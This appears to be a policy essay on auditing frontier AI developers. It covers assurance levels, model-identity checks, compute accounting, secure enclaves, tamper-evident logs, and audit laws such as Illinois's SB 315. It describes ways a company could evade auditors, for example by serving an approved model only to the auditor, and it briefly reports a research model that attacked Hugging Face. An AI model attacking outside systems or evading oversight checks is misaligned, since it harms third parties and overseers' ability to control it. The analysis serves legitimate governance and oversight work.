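| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also process records and staff interviews | Also system logs, test results and monitoring tools |
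| Grading | Promises as written | A few controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays some actions until a few key areas comply | It delays some actions until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company likes | Every year | Every year |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of complying developers and 90% of violating ones would pass a review of their organisation charts and board minutes. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it would raise an outsider's confidence in compliance from 70% to 72%. Homewood and colleagues think that leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as their first review, and the difference matters a great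 deal.

Homewood and colleagues concede that even a comprehensive review has drawbacks. Reviewers learn about a company's security and could leak or misuse what they learn. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, which smaller companies may not be able to spare. A mistaken verdict either creates false confidence in a company or unfairly damages its reputation. And if staff know when the reviewer is coming, they may follow the rules only for those weeks. Timing the review to a model's release would make use of this, because staff would then follow the rules when it matters most.

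Banks and cloud companies already limit the risk of leaks by vetting reviewers, restricting what each one can open and recording which files they read. It is harder to prevent reviewers from being lenient. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company choose a reviewer that sells it no other services, but the company would still choose its own reviewer, as factories chose their own auditors under Gujarat's old system.

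### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors assign each verdict one of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how far to trust it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 |
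|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; a little internal information; signed statements | Tests for dangerous abilities and interviews a few key staff | Ready |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents | Repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
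| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Monitors continuously and reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and the physical facilities | Verifies the hardware, inspects at short notice and uses several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers evidence directly but assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at these two levels can find errors but are "less likely to be able to detect fraud", meaning intentional deception. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment unless the company has tampered with the monitoring itself.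 AAL-4 borrows from arms control and aims to detect cheating even by a determined, well-funded party.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were "not yet technically and organizationally feasible" in January 2026, and the dates in the table assumed that significant investment would start soon. For now, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers, which are the levels least able to detect deception. Starting there is reasonable because many lapses are honest mistakes, but a company that advertises a clean audit should say which level the audit met.

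METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic were similar to an AAL-2 audit in length and in the use of interviews, but METR studied the pace of research, not whether the company followed its rules.

### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its biological weapons classifier runs on all traffic. Before testing anything, the auditor and the developer have to agree on whether "all traffic" includes conversations with staff, test runs, and copies of the model on a customer's own servers. If they settle this only after the auditor finds an unprotected channel, they will end up arguing about whether the claim covered it.

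An AAL-1 auditor would send dangerous requests to the public product and count how many the classifier blocked. For every other channel, the auditor would rely on a signed statement from the company, which would omit any gap the company didn't know about. The auditor could therefore conclude only that the classifier worked on the product they tested.

At AAL-2, the auditor could examine logs and configuration files for a sample of channels. If a company has 40 channels and one has no classifier, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Comparing totals would work better. If the billing system recorded 50 million conversations in a month and the classifier processed 48 million, the company would have to explain the other 2 million. But the totals come from the company, so an employee who wanted to hide a channel could leave it out of both.

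An AAL-3 auditor could inspect every channel and would receive an automatic alert if someone later switched the classifier off. The auditor could also look for channels missing from the company's list by checking which of the company's computers were running models. An accidental gap would be unlikely to last eleven months, though a deliberate one might still survive if the company fed false data to the monitoring system.

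At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be running a secret copy of the model without the classifier. The chips would report what software they were running, inspectors would visit data centres at short notice, and employees could earn a bounty for revealing computing power that the company had not accounted for. The auditor could then conclude that the company was not running such a copy on any significant scale, barring an evasion method nobody had thought of.

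For this claim, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-3 provides most of the added protection against honest error. AAL-4 is worth the extra expense mainly when the developer has both a strong motive to cheat and the skill to do it.

### When the audited system is safe and the company is not

An audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

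An auditor might examine only the developer's best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A perfect audit of the ChatGPT that customers use would have revealed nothing about the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

The system may also change after the audit. A developer can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool without changing the model itself. If relevant settings change at random times, on average once every two weeks, the chance that none has changed a month after the audit is about 12%. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

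Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but answer it in harmless-looking pieces across several, or when another program combines its actions. Good security in one place can also distract from poor security elsewhere. A company may guard its public product well but store its model weights carelessly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without a classifier.

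Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is right for assessing how dangerous the company is. A narrow audit may be more useful for checking a single promise, provided the auditor states clearly what was left out, because the auditor can examine one thing thoroughly.

### Checking which model is running, and on what

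An auditor who tests one model while customers use another learns little about the one customers use. The auditor can compare the two by sending both the same questions many times and checking whether the answers follow the same pattern. The repetition is necessary because models usually choose their words partly at random. If the audited model answers "blue" 30% of the time when asked to name a colour, and the public one does so 40% of the time, the auditor would need about 350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. The patterns across many different questions can together help distinguish one model from another.

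The auditor has to collect the public model's answers through ordinary accounts. Otherwise, the company could recognise the auditor and serve it the approved model, much as software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. A mismatch between the public and approved models' answers can also have an innocent cause, since compressing a model to make it cheaper to run slightly changes its answers. A match provides no evidence about models that the public can't use.

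An auditor can look for undisclosed models by checking how a company has used its computing power. The auditor counts the company's chips from purchase records and data centre bills, calculates how much computing they could have done, subtracts the declared training, testing and customer use, and asks about whatever is left. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days, which is the amount of training computation at which a model comes under SB 53's main duties.

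If the auditor can account for 95% of the operations, the remaining 5% is too small to hide such a training run in one month, but a company could hide one by spreading it over about 19 months. Running an existing model without its classifier would be even easier to hide, because it takes far less computing than training a new one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that computing is hard to account for and expect auditors at the lower levels to take such figures on trust.

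A different tool lets an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Some chips have a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. An evaluation inside one could work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a test program, and each computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
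2. The enclave loads the program, computes the hash itself and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The auditor checks the signature and the hash, which together show that a genuine chip is running the agreed program.
4. The company sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted test questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
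5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the signed results, with a hash of the model it tested.

The company never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the model's weights. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried its PySyft system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Brundage and colleagues. Tampering with the chip would still make the results worthless, so the plans for AAL-4 include taking apart a sample of chips to look for signs of it.

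Cryptography can also protect records of how a company trained a model. In one approach, the company saves copies of the model at regular points during training and publishes a hash of each copy and of the data used in between. If it later changes any of them, the hashes won't match. An auditor then picks some stretches of the training at random, repeats them, and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. If the company divided the training into 1,000 stretches and falsified 100 of them, repeating 30 would expose it with a probability of about 96%, using around 3% of the computation of the original training. If it falsified only one, the probability would be 3%.

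A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular answer came from a particular model without revealing the model or repeating the calculation in front of the auditor. But producing the proof takes much more computing than producing the answer, so the method is more practical for a few important test results than for all of the company's traffic.

Nobody knows yet what full audits with these tools would cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

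### Genuine records can still be incomplete

All of these tools are better at proving that a record is authentic than that no record is missing. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes or deletes an old entry breaks the chain. But the log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. A tamper-evident log of Anthropic's classifier decisions would have passed every check during the eleven months when the classifiers and their logging were off on the contractors' platforms.

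Similarly, a signed result from a secure enclave proves that a certain model got a certain score, but it doesn't show whether the company ran the test 20 times on slightly different models and submitted only the best result. The auditor could prevent this by making the company register each test before running it and treating any registered test without a result as a failure. The company might still practise in secret on other chips, though it wouldn't have the auditor's questions.

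To check that a company's records are complete, an auditor needs a total that the company can't easily change. A system separate from the classifier could number every conversation as it arrives, so that the auditor could notice any missing from the classifier's records. The number of chips is an even better total, because a company can't run a model without hardware, and suppliers and electricity companies keep their own records. This is why Brundage and colleagues emphasize accounting for computing at the higher levels. A company could still rent chips under another name, which an auditor would probably discover only if an employee revealed it.

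### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, SB 315, largely resembles those of California and New York, but it also requires each large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

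Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 will check whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols", as the law firm Akerman puts it, so the standard is largely one that developers set themselves. Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify this adherence. SB 315 also has rules on auditors' access and reporting, how long records are kept and what becomes public, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*.

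This improves on SB 53, under which outsiders like the Midas Project had to build their cases from public documents. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for its internal records on the missing risk tiers. But Illinois shares California's main weakness, which is that a developer that promises little can easily pass. Developers also hire their own auditors. The value of a pass will depend on how much auditors can see in practice. If they spend a few weeks reading documents and testing one product, they will be working at AAL-1 and will probably miss any deliberate deception.

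Some developers will have auditors sooner. In early December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to have an independent committee of their boards meet by January 31 to review compliance. These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether it has assigned the auditor useful work.

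### What developers support

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed SB 315, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the bill formalised several measures that leading developers already take voluntarily. If so, the law will change their conduct less than that of rivals that have not taken these measures. The companies may also have wanted to avoid something stricter. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers modelled the bill on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, to create a "de facto" national standard.

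Anthropic has since circulated its own draft federal law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the draft lists, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

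That condition would ban the most direct kind of bribe, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the next year. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that it also matters who picks the auditor and whether anyone re-checks the work. Brundage and colleagues go further than Anthropic and would require someone other than the company to fund AAL-3 audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft more broadly, arguing that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

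### Government evaluators inside the companies

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would instead embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or publicly. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

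Resident evaluators have several advantages over yearly auditors. They don't depend on the company for fees, they can notice changes between audits, and staff can get to know them well enough to confide in them. Their constant presence would also make it hard for a company to behave well only during inspections. Because the government would write the standards, a company couldn't make compliance easier by promising less.

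The draft still mainly addresses whether models are safe, not whether companies keep their promises. Its evaluators might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, if testing a model doesn't count as deploying it. They could have helped if they had seen the alert on June 27 and had the power to stop the test. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

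Government evaluators can also come under pressure from their own superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, nominally an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted a company to succeed, or to suffer, might influence what its evaluators found. Evaluators who spend years in the same building as the people they inspect may also grow too close to them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes resident evaluators useful.

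The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only roughly five frontier developers to inspect now, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a compulsory test means little if companies can release a model whenever the government fails to finish in time. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default.

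### Objections to compulsory audits

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. This risk is real and grows with the auditor's access, so the audits best able to detect deception are also the riskiest for the company. Secure enclaves and supervised reading rooms reduce the risk for some material. They work less well for interviews and internal messages, because the auditor has to understand these and can't forget them. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers already share sensitive information with financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers, so the need for secrecy is more a reason to set careful confidentiality terms than to refuse an audit.

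Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue and a $5 million audit would cost 1%, plus staff time. Requiring the same audit of much smaller companies could drive some of them out of the market, so it makes sense to exempt them unless they build equally dangerous models.

The shortage of auditors may be more serious. Few people understand both frontier AI and auditing, and AI companies compete to hire them. If six developers look for auditors in the same month, they may end up hiring firms that know little about AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams of subcontractors and an accreditation scheme, but neither produces new experts quickly. A small government team might use the existing experts more efficiently than several competing firms. Lawmakers could also start with the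 promises that are easiest to check, such as running a classifier on every channel, which an ordinary security auditor could verify.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking, where a company collects the right documents but nothing improves. This is most likely when a framework is vague, so Homewood and colleagues want developers to replace optional wording with promises that name a condition and a response. For instance, a company could state which test result would require it to consult outside experts, instead of writing that it *may* consult them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, not just confirm the results of the company's tests.

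In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, because neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own commitments. A mandate would stop companies from avoiding audits, but auditors could still be lenient. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Such a body could repeat a random share of each auditor's checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and publish how often the auditor had missed something.
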